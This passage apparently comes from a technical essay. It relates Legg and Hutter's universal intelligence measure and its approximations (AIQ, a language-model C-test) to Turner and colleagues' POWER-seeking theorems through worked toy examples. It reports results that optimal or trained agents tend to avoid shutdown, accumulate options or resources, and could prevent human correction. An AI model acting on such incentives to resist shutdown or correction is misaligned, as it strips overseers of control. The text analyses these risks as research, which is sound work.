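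Legg and Hutter see this as a limit on tests of intelligence, not a flaw in the definition. They compare intelligence to randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularities of any kind. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for many. If randomness were defined as passing those checks, someone could construct a sequence that followed a pattern but still counted as random.

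### Early approximations

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. They avoided calculating complexity by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. A program of a given length then comes up with a probability of 1/2 for each bit, so short programs appear more often and the weights take care of themselves. The score is a plain average:

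```
AIQ(π)  =  (1/N) × [ total reward π earned in N randomly drawn programs ]
```

Several programs can produce the same environment, and all of them count, whereas Υ uses only the shortest.

They used BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions, as the reference machine and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, and about 90% stayed within the limit. Since they couldn't check whether a program kept total reward under the cap, they instead used rewards between −100 and +100 and trials of fixed length. The first bit of each program determined whether its rewards were reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), who were developing their own universal test, had suggested this baseline.

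Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the order that the researchers had expected:

- Random, which scored zero.
- Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ), a version that also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
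- HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate as well.
- MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a limited model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because it learned slowly. Its score rose when it ran more simulations, but seemed to level off as its model grew. The results were much the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols BF used. However, all these experiments used versions of one reference machine, and the researchers say that no experiment could show the test to be correct, only that the theory behaves as expected when approximated.

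Ondřej Vadinský later tried to reproduce the results. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) reports close agreement for Freq and the three Q-learning agents but different values for MC-AIXI, which had ranked first. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) applied the test to two deep reinforcement learning methods. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum AIQ as ordinary Q-learning, but the scores differed widely when training was short. The test may therefore be better at separating fast learners from slow ones than at ranking agents by their final performance.

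Schaul and colleagues proposed sampling games instead of arbitrary programs. Their complexity measure adds the logarithm of a game's running time to the length of its description, which makes the measure computable. The agent would practise for as long as it chose and then declare itself ready, and only games played after that would count towards its score. Without this rule, time spent exploring might lower an agent's score.

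### Recent work

Researchers still use Υ, mostly as a reference point. Genewein and colleagues use it to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, but say their use of the score is "not literal" and set no numerical thresholds. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a weighted list of finitely many tasks and examines how much energy a system uses for the intelligence it shows.

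The most developed recent test is a new version of the C-test, which is related to Υ. José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced the original in 1998. Test-takers give the next item in a sequence, and each question's difficulty is graded by the complexity of the pattern. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, rebuilds the test with language models as the reference machines. A pattern's description can now be a phrase such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its complexity in bits is a measure of how improbable those words are under a language model given the start of the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model needs to work out the answer. Common knowledge therefore adds little to a pattern's complexity, whereas in the original C-test every pattern had to be built from a few elementary operations.

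Hernández-Orallo gave the new test to twelve language models. Their performance fell as the calculated difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79), and their scores agreed fairly well with an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI (correlation 0.76). A separate, medium-sized language model wrote the questions, and a model with 14 billion parameters was enough to verify even those that GPT5Sol, the strongest of the twelve, could not answer.

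This test suits modern systems much better than BF programs do, but it tests only prediction. Legg and Hutter had already criticized the original C-test for this, arguing that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". An answer to one question has no effect on the next, so the test-taker can't gain or lose options.

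## What changes when the average and the maximum are exchanged

POWER and the highest possible universal intelligence score both average over goals and maximize over policies, but in opposite orders. POWER takes the best policy's result for each goal and then averages these results over goals. The highest universal intelligence score is the largest average that any single policy achieves. The order matters because an agent that knows its goal can choose a policy for that goal, while an agent that doesn't must use one policy that does well on average.

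### Why the average of the maxima is larger

To compare the two calculations, one needs to apply them to the same world and the same goals. Suppose an agent starts in a world whose dynamics it knows, and its goal comes from a known reward distribution. Let V(π, R) be the value of policy π under reward function R. The two orders then give two scores:

```
Informed score    =  average over R of [ max over π of V(π, R) ]
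Uninformed score  =  max over π of [ average over R of V(π, R) ]
```

In the farsighted limit, the informed score is the POWER of the starting state. (At lower discount rates, calculating POWER also requires subtracting the present reward and rescaling, but doing the same to both scores doesn't change which is larger.) The uninformed score is the highest score any policy could get on a version of universal intelligence that covers only this world and weights goals by the reward distribution.

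The informed score is always at least as high as the uninformed score. The proof takes three steps:

1. Pick any policy. Under each reward function, its value is at most the value of the best policy for that reward function.
2. Average both sides over the reward functions. The policy's average is at most the informed score.
3. This is true of every policy, so it is true of the one with the highest average, which is the uninformed score.

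The two are equal only if a single policy is optimal for every goal, apart from goals with a total probability of zero.

Suppose the woman with the free Saturday has to buy her ticket on Friday. She is equally likely to wake up wanting the coast, the city or the library, and only the right place is worth anything to her. Any ticket she buys has a one-third chance of being the right one. If she could wait until Saturday to choose, she would always get what she wanted. The difference of two thirds is the value of knowing the goal, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. It is the most anyone should pay to learn a fact before making a choice.

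The difference comes from missing information, not from using a single policy. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal goal-conditioned agent as one policy that takes a goal as input and, for every goal in a given set, maximises the probability of achieving it. Such a policy can contain the best plan for each goal and follow the one that matches its input, so it gets the informed score even though it is a single policy.

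An agent can also know only part of its goal. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) studies agents that train in a world without rewards, then receive a description of a reward function and must act on it at once. Researchers score these agents by their average value over many reward functions. With unlimited computing power, an agent could work out the optimal policy for every reward function in advance and get the informed score. Practical systems compress the description into a short list of numbers, so several goals may produce the same list, and the agent has to treat them alike.

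Ollivier proves that the best policy for each list is optimal for the average of the reward functions that produce it. A policy's value is a sum of visits multiplied by rewards, so averaging the values gives the same result as averaging the rewards first. If the list preserves the whole goal, the agent gets the informed score. If it preserves nothing, the agent can only optimise the average reward function of the whole distribution and gets the uninformed score.

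For example, suppose a sign at the start of the fork shows whether the reward at L is above or below 1/2, and the agent learns nothing more. If the reward is above 1/2, it averages 3/4, so the agent should go left. If it is below 1/2, it averages 1/4, so the agent should go right, where any ending averages 1/2. The agent's average reward is then 5/8. Randomising to hedge between goals would not improve this average, although Ollivier notes that this result no longer holds if the score also penalises variation from one goal to another.

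### Three timings in the fork

Without the sign, the value of knowing the goal in the fork depends on when the agent finds out.

If the agent is never told the goal, all policies do equally well, because every policy leads to one of the four endings, or to a random choice among them, and each ending has an average reward of 1/2. The start has a POWER of 4/5, so the value of knowing the goal is 4/5 − 1/2 = 3/10.

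If the agent knows all four rewards from the start, it goes to the highest one and receives 4/5 on average. Each ending is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right for 3/4 of reward functions and left for 1/4. Tarsney similarly finds that when one path offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more than 50% likely, but not certain, to take it.

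Now suppose the agent learns the four rewards just after its first move. If it went left, it is already at L and can't use the information, so its average reward is 1/2. If it went right, it can pick the best of A, B and C, so its average reward is 3/4. The best policy therefore always goes right.

| When the agent learns its goal | Best average reward | How often the best policy goes right |
|---|---|---|
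| Never | 1/2 | Any frequency, since all policies tie |
| After the first move | 3/4 | Always |
| At the start | 4/5 | For 3/4 of reward functions |

An agent that always goes right falls short of the best ending by an average of 1/5 in the quarter of cases where that ending is L. Its average loss over all cases is therefore 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20, which is the difference between 4/5 and 3/4. The agent can't avoid this loss because it can't tell in advance which cases those are.

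The agent that learns its goal late meets the definition of a drive toward power in this world, since it moves toward the state with more POWER whatever its goal turns out to be. An agent that reasons equally well but knows its goal before the first move moves toward that state only three quarters of the time.

If the agent learns its goal at the hub with probability q, going right is worth 1/2 + q/4, which is better than going left whenever q is above zero. This depends on all four endings looking equally good beforehand. If the reward at L were uniform between 0.2 and 1, it would average 0.6, and going right would be better only if q were above 0.4.

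### Waiting for a goal

The late-news case resembles one that Turner and colleagues considered, in which an agent between tasks should wait wherever its average optimal value is highest. That agent could always get from any state to any other, so where it waited mattered only if delay reduced the value it could get. In the fork, even a perfectly patient agent has to care where it waits, because it can't come back from L.

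*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) works out the general case. A person knows the true reward function and an AI assistant doesn't. The assistant can't learn more about it until some time t, when the person communicates it in full. The paper compares the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who heads for a place from which many likely customers are easy to reach, and to an empty restaurant, which prepares for a range of possible orders.

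Once the assistant knows the reward function, it should follow the best policy for it. The open question is what to do beforehand. For a given time t, they prove that the assistant's expected value has two parts:

```
Expected value  =  (1 − γ) × [ average reward collected up to time t, discounted ]
                   +  γ^(t+1) × POWER(state at time t)
```

The first part uses the average reward function because the assistant's early choices can't depend on a goal it doesn't know. The second part contains POWER because the assistant will choose the best policy for whichever goal it learns. Averaging over goals then gives an average of maxima, evaluated at the state the assistant is in when it learns the goal. If t is random, one averages the whole expression over t.

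If every state has the same average reward, the first part is the same for all policies. The best policy is then the one that maximises expected discounted POWER when the news comes. This is also true for a perfectly farsighted assistant, because rewards during the wait don't count for it. In the fork, suppose every state has an independent uniform reward, the discount rate is 0.9 and the news comes after the first move. Going right is then worth about 0.70 and going left 0.50.

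When average rewards differ, the assistant has to trade reward now against POWER later. If the news has the same probability p of arriving at each step, the assistant should act like an ordinary agent whose reward in each state is 1 − p times the state's average reward plus p times the state's average optimal value. A higher p gives more weight to the assistant's options. As the expected wait grows without limit, only the average reward still matters.

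Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli also tested in two small grid worlds whether preserving options helps in practice. In one, an agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on its way to a target square. They compared an agent that only sought the target with one that was also penalized whenever an action changed how well it could pursue 20 randomly generated goals. They then scored both under 1,000 other random reward functions, assuming that each agent learned the true function at step ten and acted optimally from then on. The penalized agent did better on 780 of the 1,000. In the other world, where the hazard was bumping into a moving person, it did better on only 493, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

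Preserving options for oneself can be bad for others. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which Legg co-wrote, gives an agent extra reward for staying able to do tasks that it might receive later. The paper notes that this reward also gives the agent an incentive to interfere with events that would make those tasks harder. An agent that might someday need a tool, for instance, would have a reason to stop other people from wearing it out. As a remedy, the paper proposes counting only the tasks that would have remained achievable if the agent had done nothing.

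The two-part formula also assumes that the assistant cannot affect when the person communicates the goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that maximising an agent's own POWER may be a bad idea when the agent shares a world with people. The agent might prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach.

### Learning the goal from reward

A policy in Legg and Hutter's setting can learn about its goal from its rewards, unlike the agent that gets no information about its goal. How much this helps depends on which moves it can undo.

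Suppose an agent knows the layout of the fork but not the rewards. Each ending's reward is fixed, and the agent learns it only by going there. In the original fork, the agent is stuck in the first ending it reaches, so it still averages 1/2. If it could return to the hub from A, B and C, it could try all three and settle in the best, and the few steps this takes wouldn't affect its long-run average. If it could also return to the start from everywhere, it could try all four endings.

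| Moves the agent can undo | Best average without being told the goal | POWER of the start | POWER of the hub minus POWER of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| Moves between the hub and A, B and C | 3/4 | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| All moves | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 |

When the agent can undo every move, it can learn by trial and error what it would otherwise have to be told. A single policy then gets the full informed score, but no state has more POWER than another. When the agent can't undo any move, the hub has much more POWER than L, but the agent learns too late to use what it learns. Trial and error therefore helps least where choices are irreversible, which is also where POWER can differ most between states. Turner and colleagues think forks leading to separate sets of endings are reasonably common in worlds with irreversible actions, but they don't estimate how common.

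An agent can also be told its goal too late. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the wrong reward function. Even if they correct the function immediately afterward, the equipment remains broken.

In the version where the agent can undo only the moves around the hub, the best policy always goes right, as it did when it expected news, because that is where it can experiment. But this requires knowing that the hub is on the right, and Legg and Hutter's agent doesn't know the dynamics either. Suppose it is equally likely to be in this fork or in its mirror image, with nothing to distinguish them before the first move. Either move then has an even chance of leading to the hub, and the best average any policy can achieve falls to 5/8. So maximising the average gives no reason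 to prefer either move, even though one leads to a state with more POWER.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that using rewards to convey the goal mixes two abilities, working out what the task is and carrying it out, and say that the results of such tests therefore need careful interpretation. Two policies could have the same low score, one because it is slow to discover what earns reward and the other because it is bad at getting reward even after quickly discovering what earns it.

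"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" reports that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. This includes worlds in which an agent can always return to every state. But a policy with only one chance to choose correctly needs some reason to expect one outcome over another before it has tried either.

### The no-free-lunch objection

When nobody reveals the goal in the fork, all policies tie. This is a small example of a more general objection to universal intelligence. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem holds, roughly, that every method does equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. So a method that beats random choice on some problems must do worse on others. Bruce Edmonds argued that universal intelligence is therefore impossible, since no agent could be better than another across all environments.

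Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because Υ gives simple environments more weight, which favours policies that expect simple patterns.

The reply is correct about the theorem, and it identifies where the differences in Υ come from. An even average over environments would include every world in which an ending's reward changes from one visit to the next for no reason. Past rewards would then not help predict future ones, so even an agent that could undo every move would gain nothing by experimenting. In the versions of the fork where trial and error works, each ending gives the same reward every time, so the average is already uneven.

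Even with unequal weights across environments, the goals within one world could have equal weights. If Υ gave equal weight to every arrangement of the same four rewards in the original fork, all policies would still tie there.

Legg and Hutter leave open whether some other theorem might limit how high a computable agent can score, though they knew of none when they wrote. Such a theorem could not apply to agents in general, because the incomputable AIXI faces no such limit. They add that if someone proved one and humans exceeded the limit, this would show that the human mind does something no computer can.

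### Power relative to an agent's abilities

So far, the agents have differed in what they know about their goals. An agent may also know its goal perfectly and still not know how to achieve it. Turner and colleagues cover this case in the variant of POWER that they define for limited agents. They represent an agent's abilities by a function, written pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the best policy the agent knows about. The variant is an average of the values that these policies actually achieve:

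```
POWER(s, pol)  =  average over R of [ rescaled value of pol(R) from the next step onward ]
```

If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

Their example is the pair of junctions with hidden actions, which the agent reaches from a shared starting state. The left junction has two easy endings, and the right junction has one easy ending and two hidden ones. Turner and colleagues consider an agent at three levels of skill. At first it knows nothing about the world and acts at random. Later, it knows everything except the two hidden actions. Finally, it knows everything. With independent uniform rewards, the scores are as follows:

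| Skill | Start | Left junction | Right junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows all but the hidden actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Knows everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The agent's power at the start rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6 as the number of endings it has learned to reach at will grows from zero to three to all five. The random agent scores the same as an agent in the fork that never learns its goal, because neither agent's behaviour depends on the goal, whether the agent doesn't know it or doesn't use it.

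Finding the hidden actions also makes the right junction more powerful than the left. It adds 1/4 to an agent's power at the right junction, 1/12 at the start and nothing at the left junction. Power therefore isn't the sum of a fixed amount for the state and a fixed amount for the agent's skill. A limited agent can gain power by moving to a better state or by improving its policies, and which state is better depends on how good its policies are.

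*General agents contain world models* describes a limited agent by its maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent, for goals up to a certain depth. With a maximum failure rate of 10%, an agent has at least a 72% chance of achieving a goal that an optimal agent would achieve 80% of the time. Because this is only a minimum, an agent can fall short by different proportions in different states, as the hidden actions illustrate, and this makes skill harder to separate from the state. If every agent fell short by its own fixed percentage everywhere, greater skill would raise the scores of all states in proportion and never change their order.

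Other researchers have since built people's limitations into measures of human power. Like POWER, the individual power measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use covers possible goals one at a time, regardless of which goal the person actually has. It applies an exponent of at least 1 to the person's chance of achieving each goal, adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm of the total. An exponent above 1 favours reliable success. For example, one person might be certain to achieve either of two goals, while another has a 50% chance of achieving any of four. If the exponent is 1, both have a total of 2. If it is 2, the totals are 2 and 1, so the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has none.

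*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that a robot should increase a measure of this kind for the people around it. The measure roughly counts the goals a person can freely choose to reach, given their information, their cognitive abilities and how others behave. It therefore depends on the robot's model of how people make decisions. The robot could raise someone's power by removing an obstacle, sharing information or helping them think more clearly. At the right junction, telling someone which two actions lead to the hidden endings would raise their power from 1/2 to 3/4 in Turner and colleagues' variant, without changing the junction itself.

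## When good performance leads to high-power states

An agent that knows all four rewards in the fork goes right for three quarters of reward functions, because that is where the best ending usually is. This suggests an argument that a high universal intelligence score brings a drive toward power with it, at least in some worlds. The argument has four premises:

1. In some world, the policy does nearly as well as possible for most goals.
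2. A policy can do nearly as well as possible only by making nearly the same choices as an optimal policy.
3. For most goals, the optimal choice leads to the side with more options.
4. The score gives those goals about equal weight.

If all four premises are true, then for most goals the policy moves toward the side with more options, which usually has more POWER. Equal weighting connects the score to the other three premises, because a high average shows good performance on most goals only if no small group of goals dominates it. Υ does not generally weight goals equally, but assuming for now that it does lets us see how much the other three premises support.

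The agent must also know its goal before it makes an irreversible choice. In the original fork, Legg and Hutter's agent sees no reward until it reaches an ending. So suppose its first observation describes the four rewards, as a written instruction might.

### What "most goals" means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) make the case for the third premise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a revised version of the paper that introduced POWER. They rearrange rewards as in their theorem about the POWER of states, but count how often each action is optimal. There are 24 ways to arrange four different rewards among the endings of the fork. The highest reward is at L in six of them and at A, B or C in the other 18. So for any four different rewards, going right is optimal in three times as many arrangements as going left.

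The general proof pairs each reward function that favours going left with one that favours going right, by swapping the rewards of L and A. Going right is better after the swap because A now has the reward that made L the best ending. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour right as favour left.

Turner and colleagues say that a comparison holds for "most" goals if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements agree with the comparison as contradict it. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split would satisfy it. But they prove that when one side has strictly more useful options, the opposite comparison does not hold for most goals.

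They apply this to choices in two ways. One result covers agents with any degree of patience. Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms and can never leave it. Each room has two places beyond its entrance. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either place, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit. The agent can do the equivalent of everything on the left, with the same timing, if it goes right, and it can also do more. Going right then tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal. The proof requires that the agent can reach each room only by choosing it at the start.

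The fork does not meet the conditions of this result. An agent that goes left reaches L on the next step and stays there, while one that goes right spends a step at the hub first. No plan on the right therefore has the same timing as going left. An agent that cared only about the next step would ignore A, B and C.

The other result covers this case because it considers only long-run average reward. In the long run, an agent can stay in a single state or cycle through several. Suppose one set of these long-run options contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the options outside them. Then for most goals, the best policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

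It follows that farsighted optimal policies tend not to settle in any particular state if they have others to choose from. They may still pass through it, as a robot may cross the centre of a room on its way somewhere else even though few goals would have it stand there forever. But an agent that enters shutdown stays there, so these policies tend not to enter it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*, at a moment when a ghost is just to the player's left. Going left ends the game, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. For most ways of rewarding those outcomes, including many unrelated to the game's usual score, the best policy does not go left.

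Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that farsighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Their theorems concern finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas Legg and Hutter's agent must rely on its history alone. The fork with a written description of its rewards is therefore a favourable case for the argument.

### When the more powerful route is a detour

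In the world Turner and colleagues use to prove that seeking POWER can be a detour, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going northeast leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. But with independent uniform rewards, going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and going northeast is optimal for the rest.

One simple layout that produces these numbers has three places to settle, X, Y and Z. North leads to X, where the agent can stay or move to a junction that leads to Y and Z. Northeast leads straight to the junction. If X has the highest reward of the three, the agent should go north. If Y or Z has the highest reward, going north only delays the agent in getting there. Each place has a one-third chance of having the highest reward.

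The two measures disagree because POWER averages amounts of reward, while the other figure counts goals. Going north gains a lot of reward for the minority of goals where X is best and causes only a short delay for the rest, so the gains outweigh the losses in the average. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median.

Every lasting option at the junction is also available from X, so going north never lowers the long-run average. A very farsighted agent that always went north would therefore lose almost nothing, while one that always went northeast would lose 1/12 on average. Near-optimal performance in this world doesn't determine how often an agent takes the more powerful route, because an agent could go north for a third of goals or for all of them and get nearly the same score.

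Such detours are impossible when the two sides of a fork share no endings. If one side of such a fork contains a relabelled copy of the other, then for farsighted agents the side with the copy tends both to have more POWER and to be optimal.

### How close to optimal a policy must be

Real policies are rarely optimal, so the argument also has to cover policies that score high without being optimal. In the fork, what we can conclude from a high score depends on how much a policy loses by going left when it should have gone right.

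Let M be the highest of the rewards at A, B and C. When M is larger than the reward at L, going left costs the difference between them. The cheapest way to go left more often is therefore to do so for goals where the two sides are almost equally good. Suppose a policy goes left whenever L is best and also whenever M is ahead by less than some amount t. With independent uniform rewards, a gap of size d has a probability density of 1 − d³, which gives:

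```
Extra share of goals for which it goes left  =  t − t⁴/4
Average reward lost                          =  t²/2 − t⁵/5
```

If t is 1, the policy always goes left. The extra share is then 3/4 and the loss is 3/10, so the average falls from 4/5 to 1/2, as expected.

To go right for only half of reward functions instead of 3/4, a policy has to go left for another quarter of them. This requires a t of about 0.251 and lowers the policy's average by about 0.031. Any policy that averages more than about 0.769 must therefore go right for at least half of reward functions. The table gives this minimum for other averages.

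| Average reward | Share of the optimum | Must go right for at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 100% | 75% of reward functions |
| 0.795 | 99.4% | 65% |
| 0.769 | 96% | 50% |
| 0.673 | 84% | 25% |
| 0.500 | 62.5% | 0% |

These limits apply to every policy, including one that sometimes picks the wrong ending at the hub, because such mistakes only lower its average.

The premise that near-optimal value requires near-optimal choices therefore holds only loosely in the fork, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the share of reward functions that a policy gets wrong. A policy that wrongly goes left for a tenth of reward functions loses only 0.005, while one that does so for a quarter loses about six times as much.

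A higher score also doesn't always mean going right more often. A policy that always goes right averages 0.75, and the best policy that goes right only half the time scores higher. Above a certain point, improving the score means learning when to give up the extra options.

The threshold of 96% depends on how widely the rewards vary. If all four rewards were between 0.45 and 0.55, the optimum would be 0.53, and a policy that always went left would still average 0.50, or 94% of the optimum. The threshold for going right half the time would rise to over 99%. A score close to the maximum is therefore informative only if the choice between the two sides substantially affects the reward.

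### Decisions that change with the reward

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't require optimal policies. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from left to right if a single rearrangement turns every setting for which the procedure favours left into one for which it favours right. At least as many settings then favour right as favour left. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour right as favour left. An optimal agent in the fork has three such rearrangements, which swap L's reward with that of A, B or C.

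Many procedures are retargetable. In a simplified *Pac-Man* with three endings (death, a cherry and an apple), an agent that picks the ending it values most is retargetable away from death. So is an agent that picks an ending at random, since it is already more likely to pick one of the two endings in which it survives than to pick death. A "stubborn" agent that picks death whatever the setting is not retargetable.

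An agent can tend toward more options without being skilled. If it picked one of the fork's four endings at random, it would go right three quarters of the time, as often as an optimal agent does, but its average reward would be only 1/2.

The prediction also depends on what the reward applies to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. If the agent picks whichever first action has the highest reward, it is retargetable in four ways from climbing down to something else, so it tends not to climb down. By the same theorem, an agent that chooses by final outcomes would tend to climb down if that were the only way to survive, because survival leaves it more outcomes to choose from. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that are retargetable only over immediate actions as less concerning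 and also less useful.

Learning algorithms can be retargetable too, if they are good enough at exploring. Suppose an algorithm's reward depends on which items the player is carrying at the end. There is a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the items are worth. A better explorer stays for the key if the key is worth more, and leaves for the sword if their values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that is much better at exploring, to be even more retargetable. They speculate that more capable algorithms are more retargetable in general.

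They describe retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. Legg and Hutter's agent combines the two, because it learns within each environment and then acts on what it has learned. This raises the question of whether a high Υ amounts to retargetability by reward.

In the fork with a written description, good performance nearly guarantees that a policy that goes left for one goal will go right once the rewards of L and A swap places. Suppose a policy that doesn't randomise falls short of the optimum by at most 0.05 for every arrangement of the rewards, and that it goes left when L has a reward of 0.9 and A has a reward of 0.6. After the swap, going left would fall short by at least 0.3, so the policy must go right. The same reasoning works unless the two rewards are within 0.05 of each other.

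However, this requires more than a high Υ. The policy's shortfall must be small for every arrangement, while a high Υ limits only the weighted average. The policy must also learn the rewards in time. Without the written description, its first move can't depend on the rewards, so changing them can't retarget that move. A policy that always goes left in that fork can't be retargeted any more than the agent that always picks death, yet it does as well as any other policy there.

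### Goals learned in training

A trained agent may pursue a goal it learned during training instead of responding to new rewards. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the counting argument to such an agent. They start from its training-compatible goals, meaning all the reward functions for which its behaviour during training was optimal. There is usually more than one such function. In the video game *CoinRun*, agents train on levels with a coin at the far end, so both "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit their behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, an agent ignored it and ran to the end.

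Suppose the trained agent reaches an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. The agent's behaviour in training gives no information about the rewards of these states, so rearranging those rewards in a training-compatible goal gives another training-compatible goal. If shutting down is optimal for the first goal, we can make a second by swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. If rewards are never negative and the agent is patient enough, it does better under the second goal by avoiding shutdown.

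If there are n such states to return to, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. This is three quarters for three states and 99% for 99 states.

Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, that goal is chosen at random from those compatible with its training, and the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The result depends mostly on the random choice, because it makes the rewards of unfamiliar states unrelated to those of familiar ones. That is a strong assumption about systems that are useful largely because they generalise from familiar cases to new ones.

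This theorem also differs from the argument from a high score because it is about an agent with a single unknown goal, while the argument is about a policy that performs well for many goals, each of which it can discover.

### Random desires and the costs of power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts that power may be valuable to have but denies that this makes it rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and could easily fail.

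The risk of failing to reach the hub can reverse the result in the fork. Suppose that going right reaches the hub with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent with a reward of zero. Going right is then optimal for 3p/4 of reward functions, which is exactly half when p = 2/3. When p is lower, going left is optimal for most reward functions, although the hub is as powerful as before.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare actions along with everything that might follow from them, including failure. But it limits where they apply, because an attempt that may fail badly isn't guaranteed to contain a relabelled copy of the safe alternative.

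Gallow then considers a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. There can still be a general tendency toward power, as the fork shows. In any pair of endings, such as L and A, each is equally likely to be the better one, but going right is optimal for three quarters of reward functions because it leads to three endings instead of one.

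Gallow's analysis of sequences of choices finds something similar. Sia's choices are biased toward leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The bias toward having more choices later may overlap with these in a particular decision, but Gallow doesn't consider it a bias toward power in any ordinary sense. More options can mean more time spent deliberating, and having more options than others can cause resentment.

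The biases can also conflict. An attempt to take over the world might give Sia more choices later but would leave a great deal to chance. Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. Gallow also invited critics of this way of distributing probability over desires to suggest a better one. Universal intelligence supplies a distribution through the weights it gives to environments, but those weights aren't the same for all desires.

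Tarsney's doubts about prediction start from a different definition of power. On this definition, an agent is more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). If one position extends that range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, an agent with randomly generated goals is almost certain to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close off others.

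A four-outcome version of Tarsney's example shows the difficulty. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table shows what each position is worth to two kinds of agent.

| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
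| Likes every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the position that rules out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the position with a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one agents are more likely to choose without knowing more about their goals. POWER gives a complete ranking only because it is calculated from a particular reward distribution. With four independent uniform rewards, both positions have a POWER of exactly 0.6.

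Tarsney replies that this difficulty matters less when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would be in almost the best possible position for every goal, so its choice would no longer depend on which kind of power suits its goal. The agent might still not seek such power if the attempt required too great a sacrifice or if it already expected a very good outcome. Tarsney also thinks the usefulness of power may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do in a world where no one can hope for that much control.

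One person's power in this sense doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer.

### Whether rearranged goals matter

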